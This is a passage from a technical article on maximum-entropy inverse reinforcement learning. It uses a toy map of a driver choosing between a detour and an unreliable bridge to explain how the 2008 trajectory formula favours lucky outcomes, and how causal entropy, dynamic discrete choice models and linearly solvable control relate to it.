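Along a trajectory, the intermediate partition values cancel, which leaves the exponentiated reward times the true transition probabilities, divided by the partition value of the starting state. Equation 4 therefore describes an agent that follows an ordinary policy in a world with altered transition probabilities.

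A planner that uses these action probabilities in the real world chooses the shortcut one time in three. The bridge is closed on half of those trips, so one trip in six ends in the queue. The average return is −15.8, compared with almost exactly 1 under Equation 4.

This distortion is separate from a bias in the usual entropy of trajectories. Gleave and Toyer show that the entropy of a policy's trajectories is the sum of the entropy of the agent's choices and the entropy of the transitions. Maximising the total therefore favours actions with uncertain outcomes, even without any reward. This is why maximising entropy over the small map's three trajectories gave the shortcut a probability of 2/3. Equation 4 removes this bias by multiplying by the transition probabilities. With all rewards at zero, the three trajectories have weights 1, 1/2 and 1/2, so each road gets probability 1/2. When the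 shortcut's outcomes have different values, Equation 4 still gives it too much weight. Gleave and Toyer recommend causal entropy, which counts only the agent's choices, for stochastic problems.

### What the fit infers about a cautious driver

Suppose a driver makes 200 trips and takes the detour on 198 of them. One of the two shortcuts ends in town and the other in the queue. An observer would naturally suppose that the driver fears the queue. If s1 has no reward, however, Equation 4 cannot reproduce the driver's behaviour. With a reward of 1 at s2 and w3 at s3, it gives the detour a probability of

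e / (e + (e + exp(w3))/2).

As w3, the weight on the queue, becomes more negative, the predicted probability of taking the detour rises towards 2/3 but never exceeds it. So no penalty on the queue, however severe, can explain why someone takes the detour 99 per cent of the time.

A fitting program that has a feature for s1 will use it instead. If the rewards at s2 and s3 stay at 1 and −100, the detour's probability reaches 99 per cent when exp(w1) = 49.5, or w1 = 3.90. A driver who is avoiding a risk then appears to prefer s1 for its own sake.

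The mistake matters once the town repairs the bridge. A driver who feared only the queue would then have no preference, but the learned reward still gives the detour a probability of 49.5/50.5, or 98 per cent. An inferred reward is supposed to remain useful when the dynamics change, but this one fails to.

The result is stranger when the program fits all three weights. The maximum-likelihood fit of Equation 4 must match the observed frequencies of the three trajectories, which are 0.99, 0.005 and 0.005. The two kinds of shortcut are equally frequent in the record and equally likely under the dynamics, so the fit must give s3 the same reward as s2, with no penalty for the queue. It sets w1 to ln 99, or 4.60. In effect, the unlucky trip counts as evidence that the driver was willing to end up in the queue. With this reward, the driver still takes the detour 99 per cent of the time after the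 repair.

The 2008 formula doesn't necessarily distort every reward this badly. The small map combines an extreme penalty with a single gamble that determines the outcome of the whole trip. If a robot sometimes slips into a neighbouring square but can easily recover, the possible next states have similar values, so the variance term is small.

### The published algorithm uses two sets of transitions

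The algorithm that Ziebart and colleagues published does not compute the maximum-likelihood fit of Equation 4 exactly. Its backward pass uses the risk-seeking backup to compute action probabilities, but its forward pass computes expected visits with the true transition probabilities instead of the tilted ones. The gradient of Equation 4's likelihood requires the tilted ones, because it is the difference between the demonstrated feature counts and their averages under Equation 4. The true and tilted probabilities are the same when each action has only one possible outcome.

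If the program uses the true transitions and reaches a point where the feature counts match, they match for the policy as it would really run, with the bridge closed half the time. Abbeel and Ng's guarantee of equal return then applies. An exact likelihood fit guarantees a match only under the tilted transitions. However, the update with the true transitions is no longer the gradient of Equation 4's likelihood, so the earlier proof that the fit cannot stop at a false peak does not cover it. Ziebart and colleagues claim that property only for deterministic MDPs.

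A good policy need not come with a good reward, though. For the cautious driver, the forward pass matches the counts as soon as the program takes the detour 99 per cent of the time. Many weights achieve this, namely all those with

exp(w1) = 49.5 · (1 + exp(w3 − w2)).

The weight at s1 is 3.90 if the penalty at s3 is severe and 4.60 if there is no penalty. The solution the program finds depends on its starting weights. From zero, each plain gradient step changes w1, w2 and w3 in the proportions 1, 1/2 and −1/2, and the weights end at about 3.92, 1.96 and −1.96. These weights give the queue a lower reward than the town, but they still account for most of the driver's caution as a liking for s1. After the repair, the program predicts that the driver will take the detour 98 per cent of the time.

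The demonstrations can also reflect luck. If two of 200 trips take the shortcut, the bridge will be open both times in one record out of four, and that record will contain no visit to the queue. In a footnote, Ziebart and colleagues suggest removing this noise with an expectation-maximisation procedure, which would alternate between fitting the model to the observed feature counts and improving those counts by running the resulting policy in the MDP. They say that the likelihood for this version is not convex and that they lack the space to set it out. The procedure would correct for unusual luck in the sample but leave the risk-seeking backup in place.

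In the abstract of *Human Behavior Modeling with Maximum Entropy Inverse Optimal Control* (2009), Ziebart and colleagues list an extension to stochastic dynamics among the paper's new contributions.

### How publications from 2026 present the formula

Recent papers still introduce MaxEnt IRL with the exponentiated reward, often without the transition probabilities. *Multi-Objective Constraint Inference using Inverse reinforcement learning* (2026) defines the partition function as a sum over "all possible trajectories originating from the start state" and includes no factor for transition probabilities. This definition is complete if the environment is deterministic. On the map with the unreliable bridge, it would treat the lucky shortcut as being as easy to obtain as the detour and give each probability 1/2.

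Rusu, Praturu and colleagues (2026), in *Hyperbolic Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, give the same formula and say that MaxEnt IRL handles "environmental stochasticity" by modelling a full distribution over trajectories. Their contribution is to compute the reward from distances in a curved space. One test used a 32 by 32 grid of coloured objects in which a random action replaces the intended one 30 per cent of the time. Their hyperbolic rewards did better there than a linear reward and a neural network. The comparison varies the form of the reward but not the model of random outcomes, so it provides little evidence about the approximation.

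The computation may also differ from the printed formula. Rusu and colleagues use soft value iteration to obtain the stochastic policies they evaluate. As Gleave and Toyer define it, this procedure averages the values of the next states rather than their exponentials, which avoids the bonus for risk. If the training program does the same, the method is sounder than the printed formula.

*Maximum Entropy Semi-Supervised Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Audiffren, Valko and colleagues, 2026) presents Equation 4 with its approximation sign, for what it calls a "(stochastic) MDP", but states neither assumption. The paper has a 2026 copyright line, but its newest reference dates from 2013, so it is better evidence of earlier practice than of current practice. The method adds unlabelled trajectories to the expert's and otherwise keeps the 2008 backward and forward passes. Audiffren and colleagues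 found that the exponentials could cause numerical problems when weights grow without limit, so they capped each weight, by default at 500. With random outcomes, rewards on that scale can bring the backup close to planning for the best case.

In the textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy*, Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues (2026) are more careful about where the plain formula applies, saying that it "only holds for deterministic environments". For stochastic environments they multiply it by the transition probabilities, which gives Equation 4, but they write an equals sign where the 2008 paper has an approximation sign, and they mention neither assumption. They then fit the weights by maximising the likelihood of the demonstrations under this distribution. For the driver with 198 detours in 200 trips, and one feature for each of the three places, this procedure gives s1 a weight of 4.60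 and makes the queue as attractive as the town.

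## Maximum causal entropy from 2010

Ziebart, Bagnell and Dey (2010), three of the 2008 model's four creators, replaced its treatment of chance in *Modeling Interaction via the Principle of Maximum Causal Entropy*. Their model reflects the fact that an agent learns what state an action leads to only after taking it, so future states cannot influence earlier actions. The model still matches feature counts and maximizes uncertainty, but only the uncertainty in the agent's choices. Ziebart (2010) developed the idea in his doctoral thesis, *Modeling Purposeful Adaptive Behavior with the Principle of Maximum Causal Entropy*. Ziebart, Bagnell and Dey (2013), in *The Principle of Maximum Causal Entropy for Estimating Interacting Processes*, describe it more abstractly as estimating an unknown process from its interactions with a known one. On the small map, the driver's choices are the unknown process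 and the bridge is the known one.

### Conditioning on the past only

One can write the probability of a sequence of actions, given a sequence of states, in two ways. Ordinary conditioning gives each action access to all the states, including later ones:

P(a|s) = ∏ P(a_t | s_0, …, s_T, a_0, …, a_{t−1}).

Causal conditioning stops at the present:

P(a‖s) = ∏ P(a_t | s_0, …, s_t, a_0, …, a_{t−1}).

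Ziebart and colleagues took the double-bar notation from information theory, where Kramer had used it in 1998 to study communication channels with feedback. It is unrelated to the double bar in the KL divergence.

Consider again the driver who takes the shortcut one time in four. Someone who knows all the states of a trip knows which road the driver took, because only the detour passes through s1. Under ordinary conditioning, the driver's choice therefore has an entropy of zero. Under causal conditioning, the observer knows only that the driver is at s0, so the shortcut has probability 1/4 and the entropy is 0.562. Causal entropy is the sum of these entropies over all the choices in a trip:

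H(a‖s) = Σ H(a_t | s_0, …, s_t, a_0, …, a_{t−1}).

In an MDP, where the policy needs only the current state, the causal entropy is the expected sum of −ln π(a_t|s_t) over time steps. It is never smaller than the ordinary conditional entropy, which also conditions on future states, because extra information cannot increase uncertainty on average.

The entropy of whole trajectories contains a further term. If the starting state is fixed, the chain rule for entropy gives

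H(τ) = Σ H(s_{t+1} | s_t, a_t) + Σ H(a_t | s_t),

where the first sum is the entropy of the transitions and the second is the causal entropy. For this driver, the total is 0.7356, of which 0.5623 comes from the choice of road and 0.1733 from the bridge, which adds ln 2 on a quarter of the trips. The driver can change how often the bridge matters but not how unpredictable it is. The observer, who already knows the transition probabilities, has no reason to prefer policies that expose the driver to more chance. With no constraints on averages, maximising causal entropy gives the shortcut a probability of 1/2 instead of 2/3.

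### Deriving the soft value recursion

The new problem is to find the policy π that

maximises E[−Σ ln π(a_t|s_t)], subject to E[f(τ)] = f̃ and Σ π(a|s) = 1 in every state,

with the transition probabilities given. In 2008 the unknowns were the probabilities of trajectories. Here they are the probabilities of actions, so every candidate solution is realisable.

As before, a vector of multipliers θ enforces the feature averages. If r(s,a) = θ·φ(s,a), the Lagrangian is

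Λ(π, θ) = E[Σ (r(s_t,a_t) − ln π(a_t|s_t))] − θ·f̃.

For fixed θ, the last term is constant, and the rest is an expected return with a bonus for unpredictable choices. One can maximise it by working backwards from the end of the trip. Suppose V(s') is the best attainable total from each next state. Then action a in state s offers

Q(s,a) = r(s,a) + γE[V(s')],

with γ = 1 if there is no discounting. Gleave and Toyer discount the entropy bonus at the same rate as the reward. It remains to choose the action probabilities at s to maximise Σ π(a|s)[Q(s,a) − ln π(a|s)]. With V(s) = ln Σ exp Q(s,a), this sum equals

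V(s) − KL(π(a|s) ‖ exp(Q(s,a) − V(s))).

The sum is largest when the KL divergence is zero, so the best policy is π(a|s) = exp(Q(s,a) − V(s)) and the best total is V(s). Gleave and Toyer reach the same policy by setting the derivatives of the Lagrangian to zero. Minimising a KL divergence over realisable distributions also gives this policy.

The 2010 backup replaces the 2008 backup's ln E[exp V(s')] with E[V(s')] and otherwise has the same form. It applies the log-sum-exp only to actions, which the agent chooses, and averages V(s') over outcomes.

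The connection with the 2008 formula becomes clear when one multiplies the action probabilities along a trajectory. Without discounting, the result is

P(τ) = ∏ P(s_{t+1}|s_t,a_t) · exp(total reward − V(s_0) − luck),

where luck = Σ (V(s_{t+1}) − E[V(s') | s_t, a_t]) measures how much better the outcomes were than their averages. If every action has one outcome, luck is zero and each transition on a feasible trajectory has probability 1. The formula then reduces to exp(total reward)/exp V(s_0), which is the 2008 model with Z = exp V(s_0), and infeasible trajectories have probability zero. With random outcomes, the causal model subtracts the luck, whereas Equation 4 leaves it in, as if the driver had arranged it.

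Discounting complicates this equivalence because the values of later states no longer cancel exactly. Gleave and Toyer restore the cancellation by raising the probability of the action at time t to the power γ^t, but the resulting weights may not sum to 1.

### The shortcut and the cautious driver

On the small map, the new recursion assigns each road its expected return. With rewards of 1 at s2 and −100 at s3, the expected return is 1 for the detour and −49.5 for the shortcut. The shortcut therefore has a probability of e^(−50.5)/(1 + e^(−50.5)), or about 10⁻²², compared with 1/3 under Equation 4. When the shortcut is taken, it leads to the town and the queue equally often, as it must in reality.

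The next table keeps the reward of 1 at s2 and varies the reward at s3. The probabilities are hand calculations.

| Reward in the queue | Shortcut probability, Equation 4 | Shortcut probability, causal entropy |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 0.500 | 0.500 |
| −1 | 0.362 | 0.269 |
| −5 | 0.334 | 0.047 |
| −100 | 0.333 | about 10⁻²² |

When the queue is only slightly worse than the town, the two models make similar predictions. As the queue gets worse, the causal model's prediction falls towards zero, but Equation 4's never falls below one third.

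Under the causal model, fear of the queue alone can explain why the driver took the detour on 198 of 200 trips. The detour must be worth ln 99, or 4.60, more than the shortcut, which is the case if the rewards are 0 at s1, 1 at s2 and −8.19 at s3. With these rewards, the two roads become equally attractive once the town repairs the bridge, as they should for a driver who fears only the queue.

The new model treats chance correctly, but different rewards can still explain the same choices if the program may also give s1 a reward. The driver's choices then determine only the sum w1 + (w2 − w3)/2, which must equal 4.60. Plain gradient steps starting from zero end at weights of about 3.06, 1.53 and −1.53. With these weights, the model still attributes much of the driver's caution to a liking for s1, and it predicts the detour on 96 per cent of trips after the repair.

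### Fitting the weights

The fitting program works as in 2008, with a backward pass to find the policy, a forward pass to find the expected feature counts, and a change in the weights proportional to the demonstrated counts minus the expected ones. With the new recursion, both passes use the same dynamics, and the update is the exact gradient of a single objective,

L(θ) = θ·f̃ − V(s_0).

V(s_0) is convex in θ because it is built from linear functions of θ by repeated averaging and log-sum-exp, both of which preserve convexity. L is therefore concave, so the program cannot get stuck at a local maximum that is not global.

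Ziebart and colleagues say that the original constrained problem is also convex, while Gleave and Toyer say that in general it is not. This apparent disagreement seems to come from the choice of variables. Expected feature counts are linear in the causally conditioned probabilities of whole action sequences, but nonlinear in the action probabilities at individual steps, because those are multiplied together.

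One can also interpret the method as maximum likelihood. The log probability of a demonstration is the sum of ln π(a_t|s_t) and the logs of the transition probabilities. The transition terms do not depend on θ, so the best weights make the observed actions most probable. This interpretation allows nonlinear rewards, such as neural networks. Gleave and Toyer point out that nonlinear rewards lack the original feature-matching justification, although they seem to work well in practice.

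The two interpretations agree exactly only if outcomes occur in the demonstrations with the same frequencies as in the dynamics. Suppose the bridge was open on both of the cautious driver's shortcuts. The record then contains two shortcuts and no visit to the queue, which no policy can match on average. A program that tries to match these counts will raise the reward of the town and lower that of the queue indefinitely. Maximum likelihood uses only the 198 detours and two shortcuts, and again requires a difference of 4.60. Ziebart and colleagues note that the constraints are achievable if the demonstrated averages are also computed with the known dynamics, so that two shortcuts count as one expected visit to the town and one to the queue. Another remedy is to allow a small tolerance in the averages.

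The forecasting game that justified ordinary maximum entropy also has a causal version, in which the forecaster predicts each action after seeing only the past. Against any policy with the required averages, the expected log loss of the causal model is V(s_0) − θ·f̃, because the effects of random transitions average to zero. Ziebart and colleagues prove that no other forecast has a lower worst-case loss. They add that maximising joint or conditional entropy and then averaging over future states gives no such guarantee. As in the original game, this result does not establish whether θ is the agent's true reward.

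### Tests with helicopters, pursuers and mechanics

Ziebart and colleagues tested the model in three simulated settings. They plotted the scores without giving the values, so readers can see which method did better but not by exactly how much.

The first test was a helicopter hovering task with linear dynamics and random disturbances. The team produced five demonstrations of 100 time steps each by adding noise to the actions of an optimal controller. They learned one cost function from these demonstrations with maximum margin planning and another with maximum causal entropy, computed the optimal controller for each, and measured its performance under the true cost.

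Maximum margin planning did poorly because no cost function makes such noisy flights optimal. The causal-entropy controller was at least as good as the demonstrations and often better, because when costs are quadratic, dynamics are linear and disturbances are Gaussian, the soft policy is the optimal controller plus Gaussian noise. The soft policy matches the true cost of the demonstrations, and removing the noise can only reduce that cost. The test shows that the method tolerates imperfect demonstrations, but it does not compare the new treatment of chance with the 2008 one.

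The pursuit-evasion test does make that comparison. Three agents moved around a four-by-four grid, each with a different probability, between 0.2 and 1, that an attempted move would succeed. Each agent also had a reward between −1 and 1 for sharing a square with each of the others. The game continued after a capture, which led to complex behaviour. For example, an evader would sometimes help its pursuer corner a more attractive target so that the pursuer would leave the evader alone.

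For each of six sets of parameters, the team generated six trajectories of 40 steps, five for training and one for testing. They compared the causal entropy model with what they call a latent conditional random field, which uses the same risk-seeking backup as the 2008 formula. The causal entropy model consistently had lower perplexity, meaning it gave the agents' actual actions higher probability.

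This is direct evidence that the correction improves prediction, though on a small scale. The simulated agents planned optimally over a randomly chosen horizon rather than following the causal model exactly, so the model's better predictions were not merely a result of its having generated the data. However, the observer knew every agent's probability of moving successfully, which an observer of real pursuers would seldom know. With several agents, fitting the model is also no longer a single concave problem. The team updated one agent at a time and accepted that the resulting policies might not be the best ones.

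In the third test, a mechanic diagnosed a car that would not start. The mechanic could test or repair one part at a time, and each action cost the owner money, earned the mechanic a profit and took time. An honest mechanic would mainly limit the owner's cost, an overbooked one would mainly limit the time, and a dishonest one would pursue profit. Because the mechanic could not see which parts had failed, the policy depended on the whole history of tests and repairs.

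The team generated actions by adding noise to each action's optimal value and choosing the action with the highest result. The maximum causal entropy model predicted these actions better than a model based on past frequencies, even with a tenth of the training data. The frequency model does not represent goals, so this result supports inferring rewards in general more than any particular treatment of chance.

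Ziebart's thesis reports applications to more than 100,000 miles of taxi driving, weeks of indoor pedestrian movement and stochastic multi-player games. The taxi routes cannot show which of the two models is better, because the road map is deterministic.

### The same equations in economics

Economists had been using almost the same model since the 1980s. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026) compares causal-entropy IRL with the dynamic logit model that Rust introduced in 1987. In that model, a person receives r(s,a) + ε(a) from action a, where ε(a) is a temporary preference that only the person can see. The person always chooses the best action, but the choices look random to the researcher because these hidden preferences keep changing.

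If these preferences follow independent Gumbel distributions with mean zero and scale σ, the choice probabilities and values are

π(a|s) = exp(Q(s,a)/σ) / Σ exp(Q(s,a')/σ) and V(s) = σ ln Σ exp(Q(s,a)/σ),

with Q(s,a) = r(s,a) + γE[V(s')]. At σ = 1, these are exactly the equations of causal entropy. With two roads, the reason is easy to see. The difference between two independent Gumbel variables follows a logistic distribution, so the probability of choosing the detour is 1/(1 + exp(Q(shortcut) − Q(detour))).

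However, the entropy term in V(s) rewards the agent for acting unpredictably in IRL, while in Rust's model it is the average benefit a person gets from the hidden preferences by choosing the best option each time. Rawat and Rust object that it is unclear why anyone should care about the entropy of their own policy. They mention an alternative by Matějka and McKay, in which entropy represents the cost of acquiring information, but note that it covers only a single choice.

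The two interpretations predict the same actions but can lead to different judgements about welfare. Suppose a driver can choose between two equally good roads and the town closes one. V falls by ln 2, or 0.69. On the economic interpretation, this is a real loss, because the driver can no longer take whichever road suits the day better. If entropy is only the modeller's way of expressing uncertainty, the driver may have lost nothing. The difference matters to economists, who often infer preferences to judge policies that nobody has tried. Rawat and Rust give the example of Gillingham and colleagues (2022), who estimated a model of Danish car owners under high taxes on new cars and used it to predict the effects of lower taxes.

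Rust's model also assumes that the hidden preferences affect the next state only through the chosen action. A driver may prefer the shortcut more on some mornings, but that preference cannot indicate whether the bridge is open. A driver who hears about the bridge on the radio violates this assumption, and the state would have to include the radio report to represent that driver correctly.

### Known dynamics and repeated planning

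Like the 2008 algorithm, causal-entropy IRL in its basic form requires the transition probabilities and has to solve a new planning problem each time the weights change. According to Rawat and Rust, one ordinary backup over all states takes on the order of |A||S|² operations, where |A| and |S| are the numbers of actions and states. The soft backup performs the same average over next states. If the state has six continuous variables, each divided into ten values, there are a million states, and each backup takes up to 10¹² operations per action. It takes far fewer if each action can lead to only a few states, as on a road map.

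With a discount factor of 0.99, each backup shrinks the error bound by only 1 per cent, so reducing it a hundredfold takes about 460 backups. Policy iteration, a standard alternative in ordinary planning, needs fewer rounds, but each round solves a system of equations, which takes on the order of |S|³ operations. A fitting program that takes a thousand gradient steps must repeat the planning a thousand times, although it can start each time from the previous values.

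Errors in the assumed dynamics lead to errors in the inferred reward. Suppose the bridge is open on 90 per cent of days but the observer assumes 50 per cent. If the reward is 0 at s1 and 1 at s2, the observer infers from the driver's caution that the queue has a reward of −8.19. With the correct probability, the bridge is closed on 10 per cent of days instead of 50, so the same caution implies that the queue's reward is five times as far below the town's, at about −45.

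### Long horizons and large populations

Later authors have extended causal entropy to problems with no final time step and to large groups of agents. In a mean-field game, each agent responds to the distribution of the whole population over states instead of to other individuals. For example, a driver's chance of joining a queue might depend on the share of the town's drivers who use the bridge. In equilibrium, each agent's policy is optimal given the population distribution, and the distribution stays the same when everyone follows that policy.

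Anahtarci, Kariksiz and Saldi (2024), in *Maximum Causal Entropy IRL in Mean-Field Games and GNEP Framework for Forward RL*, study mean-field games with discounted rewards and no final step. They fix the population distribution at the one observed in the demonstrations, which leaves a single-agent problem with known dynamics. Among the policies that preserve this distribution and match the demonstrated feature counts, they choose the one with the highest causal entropy. If they also solved for the distribution, the resulting policy might match the feature counts without being optimal for either the new population or the observed one.

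The maximum causal entropy problem is not convex in the policy. Anahtarci and colleagues make it convex by rewriting it in terms of occupation measures, which give the discounted share of time an agent spends in each state taking each action. The feature and flow constraints are linear in these shares. The researchers also prove that gradient descent with a constant step size converges to the solution at a guaranteed rate.

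Alkır, Saldı and colleagues (2026), in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Mean-Field Games with Average Reward*, replace the discounted total reward with the long-run average reward, as Wu and colleagues did in 2023 for single agents with linear rewards. Discounting normally guarantees that each soft backup brings different guesses about the values closer together. Without discounting, this is not guaranteed, and the values are determined only up to an added constant. The 2026 paper restores convergence by subtracting a common part from the transition probabilities, so that they sum to less than 1. The missing probability has an effect similar to discounting.

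Alkır and colleagues cover linear rewards and a much more flexible class based on kernels, which measure how similar situations are. In their two numerical examples, on the spread of malware and on consumer choice, the recovered policies closely match the experts'. The theory assumes that the analyst knows the population distribution and the long-run feature averages, and that every policy eventually settles into a stable pattern of visits to states.

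## Reading the formula as a prior reweighted by reward

Causal entropy replaced the 2008 formula for agents that cannot influence chance. For agents that can influence it at a certain price, the older formula is exactly right. Its general form is

p(τ) = q(τ) · exp(R(τ)) / Z,

where R(τ) is the total reward and q(τ) is the prior, the weight a trajectory has before reward counts. In Equation 4, q is the product of the transition probabilities. Suppose an agent could choose any distribution p over trajectories but had to pay KL(p‖q) units of reward for departing from the prior. Its net payoff would be

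E_p[R(τ)] − KL(p‖q) = ln Z − KL(p ‖ q·exp(R)/Z).

The last divergence is never negative, and it is zero only when p is the distribution in the formula. That distribution is therefore the best choice, and this result is exact however random the prior is.

### Agents that pay to change the odds

Todorov introduced a class of control problems with this structure in 2006. *Latent Kullback Leibler Control for Continuous-State Systems using Probabilistic Graphical Models* (2014) summarises them as problems in which the agent directly picks the probabilities of the next state. Its cost at each step is a cost for the current state plus the KL divergence between these probabilities and the passive dynamics, which are the transition probabilities without any control. *A Unifying Framework for Linearly Solvable Control* (2012) points out that without the KL term, the agent would go to the lowest-cost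 state with certainty.

Suppose an uncontrolled car at s0 on the small map goes to s1 with probability 1/2 and to s2 and s3 with probability 1/4 each. With rewards of 1 at s2 and −100 at s3, the best probabilities are 2/3, 1/3 and almost zero, as in Equation 4. The expected reward is almost 1, and subtracting the KL penalty of ln(4/3), or 0.29, leaves 0.71. Always taking the detour through s1 raises the penalty to ln 2, or 0.69, which leaves 0.31.

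In this problem, the driver can actually keep the bridge open, perhaps by paying a bridge keeper. Turning an even chance into a certainty incurs a penalty of 0.69, and the driver does this on a third of trips, which adds 0.23 to the total penalty. The other 0.06 comes from choosing the two roads unequally. The tilted transitions are no longer an error here, because the driver causes them and incurs the penalty for doing so.

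These problems are also unusually easy to solve. With z(s) = exp V(s), the best values satisfy

z(s) = exp(r(s)) · Σ p0(s'|s) z(s'),

where p0 is the passive dynamics. This equation is linear in z and contains no maximum over actions, so researchers call the problems linearly solvable. If the task has no end and the aim is a low average cost, the solution is the main eigenvector of a matrix, which a computer can find by multiplying by the matrix repeatedly. When the passive dynamics are uniform, the KL charge is a constant minus the entropy, and the problem becomes a maximum-entropy one, as *Probabilistic design of optimal sequential decision-making algorithms in learning and control* (2022) notes.

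Kappen's path-integral control applies the same idea to continuous motion. For example, a boat's rudder and the waves around it might push it in the same directions. If the waves are Gaussian with variance σ², a steady push of size u shifts the distribution of the boat's next position, and the KL divergence from the unpushed distribution is u²/(2σ²), so the KL penalty is an ordinary quadratic penalty on effort. In continuous time, such pushes can produce the best distribution over trajectories. With discrete steps they may only approximate it, because a push shifts a Gaussian without changing its shape.

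*On Entropy Regularized Path Integral Control for Trajectory Optimization* (Lefebvre and Crevecoeur, 2020) gives a way to find the push by simulation. The method simulates the boat drifting many times, weights each run by the exponential of minus its cost, and takes the weighted average of the first random push. If one run starts with a random push of +1 and has a cost of 0, and another starts with −1 and has a cost of 2, the weights are 1 and 0.135, and the estimated best push is 0.76.

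Dvijotham and Todorov (2012) write in *Linearly Solvable Optimal Control* that the key restriction is that noise and controls must act in the same subspace, so the agent can push the state only in directions where noise also moves it. Ordinary drivers don't meet this condition, because steering has no effect on whether a bridge is open. Lefebvre and Crevecoeur also object that the control cost is tied to the amount of noise, which they call a fundamental limitation. For a boat, a push of 2 has a control cost of 2 units when the waves have a standard deviation of 1, but only 0.5 when the standard deviation is 2, even though fuel doesn't get cheaper in rough weather.

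### Inferring costs when every transition is a choice

Dvijotham and Todorov (2010), in *Inverse Optimal Control with Linearly-Solvable MDPs*, inferred costs from behaviour. They say that most earlier IRL algorithms recover only the expert's policy, whereas theirs also recover the value and cost functions. In a linearly solvable problem, the policy determines both.

The equations above explain why. The agent's chosen transition probabilities are

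u(s'|s) = p0(s'|s) · exp V(s') / Σ p0(x|s) exp V(x),

so the ratio of chosen to passive probability shows how much the agent values each next state relative to the others. Once V is known, the reward follows from r(s) = V(s) − ln Σ p0(s'|s) exp V(s'). The log probability of a recorded transition is also concave in V. A program can therefore estimate the values directly from the transitions and compute the rewards afterwards, without solving a new planning problem for every trial reward. It does need to know the passive dynamics.

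The cautious driver's record contains 198 detours, one lucky shortcut and one unlucky one. Compared with the passive probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4, the driver goes to s1 1.98 times as often and to s2 and s3 only 0.02 times as often. The value of s1 is therefore ln 99, or 4.60, above that of s2, and s2 and s3 have equal values. The equal values imply that the driver doesn't mind the queue, the same strange result that the exact fit of Equation 4 gave. The inference is sound here, because a driver who could have accepted a penalty to keep the bridge open, but left the odds even, evidently doesn't mind the queue. If the driver had no such power, we could infer nothing about preferences from the even split.

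### Conditioning on success

The same formula follows from Bayes' theorem, without any penalty for control. Levine (2018), in *Reinforcement Learning and Control as Probabilistic Inference*, attaches a binary variable to each step that marks it as optimal with probability exp(r(s,a)). Since a probability cannot exceed 1, the rewards must not be positive, but subtracting the highest possible reward from every reward always ensures this. If all actions are equally likely beforehand, the probability of a trajectory given that every step was optimal is proportional to its probability under the dynamics times the exponential of its total reward.

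On the small map, subtracting 1 from the reward at the end of the trip makes it 0 in town and −101 in the queue. A trip that reaches town then counts as optimal with probability 1, and a trip that ends in the queue with probability e⁻¹⁰¹. Conditioning on optimality changes the probabilities of the three trajectories from 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4 to the values found earlier, 2/3, 1/3 and almost zero.

This is a correct inference about a past trip. If the driver took the shortcut and the trip went well, the bridge was almost certainly open. But it is poor advice for the next trip. Similarly, someone whose neighbour became rich overnight may reasonably suspect a winning lottery ticket, but that doesn't make tickets a good purchase.

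Levine derives the risk-seeking backup used in the 2008 algorithm and explains it in terms of control. The model in effect assumes that the agent can alter the dynamics as well as choose its actions, with a penalty for deviating from the true dynamics. In Todorov's problems, this penalized control over the dynamics is an explicit part of the task.

The assumption can also affect discounting. Levine treats a discount factor γ as a probability of 1 − γ, at every step, that the process ends with no further reward. The optimistic backup gives the agent some influence over this probability, so the agent can make an early end more likely when the future looks bad. With γ = 0.99 and a future worth −5, ordinary discounting gives −4.95, but the optimistic backup gives −4.09.

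The remedy is to hold the dynamics fixed. Levine considers only trajectory distributions p_π that consist of the true dynamics times some policy π, and he picks the one with the lowest KL divergence from the conditioned distribution. This is a case of variational inference, which approximates a complicated distribution by the closest member of a simpler family. The transition probabilities appear in both distributions and cancel, so that minimising the divergence means maximising

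E[Σ (r(s_t,a_t) − ln π(a_t|s_t))].

This is the causal-entropy objective for a fixed reward, and it leads to the soft recursion that averages the next state's value.

The small map shows how much the restriction matters. A driver who copies the road choices of the conditioned distribution takes the shortcut one time in three. The bridge is closed on half of those trips, so the resulting distribution has a divergence of 16.6 from the conditioned one. For a driver who always takes the detour, the divergence is only 0.41. This equals the difference between the optimistic soft value of s0, which is 1.41, and the causal one, which is 1.00. The causal value is the highest that any real policy can attain, and the extra 0.41 comes from assuming luck that the driver cannot control.

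Minimising KL(conditioned‖p_π) instead of KL(p_π‖conditioned) gives the policy that copies the road choices, with an average return of −15.8. Lefebvre and Crevecoeur describe a family of policy-search methods that minimise KL(conditioned‖p_π). This does no harm when some policy can reproduce the target distribution exactly, since both divergences are then zero for that policy. No policy can do so on the unreliable bridge, and there the order of the two distributions determines whether the driver takes the risk.

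### The 2008 formula as the closest fit to the dynamics

Equation 4 doesn't need the two assumptions that Ziebart and colleagues made to reach it, as Snoswell and colleagues showed. Instead of maximising entropy, they find the p that

minimises KL(p‖q), subject to Σ p(τ) f(τ) = f̃ and Σ p(τ) = 1,

with q(τ) equal to the probability of the starting state times the transition probabilities. Setting the derivative of the Lagrangian to zero gives

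ln p(τ) − ln q(τ) + 1 − θ·f(τ) − λ = 0, and therefore p(τ) = q(τ) · exp(θ·f(τ)) / Z(θ).

This is Equation 4 with an equals sign in place of the approximation sign. If every action has one outcome and the starting state is fixed, q is 1 for every feasible trajectory, so the objective is minus the entropy and the derivation reduces to the original one. q generally doesn't sum to 1 because it leaves out the policy; on the small map it sums to 2. The "divergence" can therefore be negative, but this doesn't change which p is best. Relative entropy IRL (2011) has the same form but includes a baseline policy in q.

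The new derivation answers the complaint that the 2008 formula rests on a heuristic argument. But the formula can still describe impossible behaviour, because the candidates for p still include every distribution over feasible trajectories, including those that no policy could produce.

Snoswell and colleagues suggest reading p as a non-stationary policy, one whose action probabilities can change from step to step. This works when each action has only one possible outcome. When outcomes are random, p also contains altered transition probabilities, and a driver cannot control the bridge by varying the policy over time. The small map has only one decision, so letting the policy change between steps makes no difference there.

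Suppose the observer records only whether each trip reaches town. The driver who takes the shortcut one time in four reaches town on 7/8 of trips. Only one real policy fits this average, since the share of trips that end in the queue is half the share of shortcuts. But the minimum-divergence distribution differs from the one this policy produces. It gives the three trajectories probabilities of 7/12, 7/24 and 1/8, so the driver takes the shortcut on 42 per cent of trips and finds the bridge open on 70 per cent of those.

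### Restricting the answer to real policies

Adding the missing restriction turns the problem into causal-entropy IRL. This is a short derivation from the definitions, not a theorem quoted from either Snoswell's paper or Levine's, although Levine's objective relies on the same cancellation. If p must equal the true dynamics times a policy, then

ln [p(τ)/q(τ)] = Σ ln π(a_t|s_t),

because the starting and transition probabilities cancel. Taking the average over p gives

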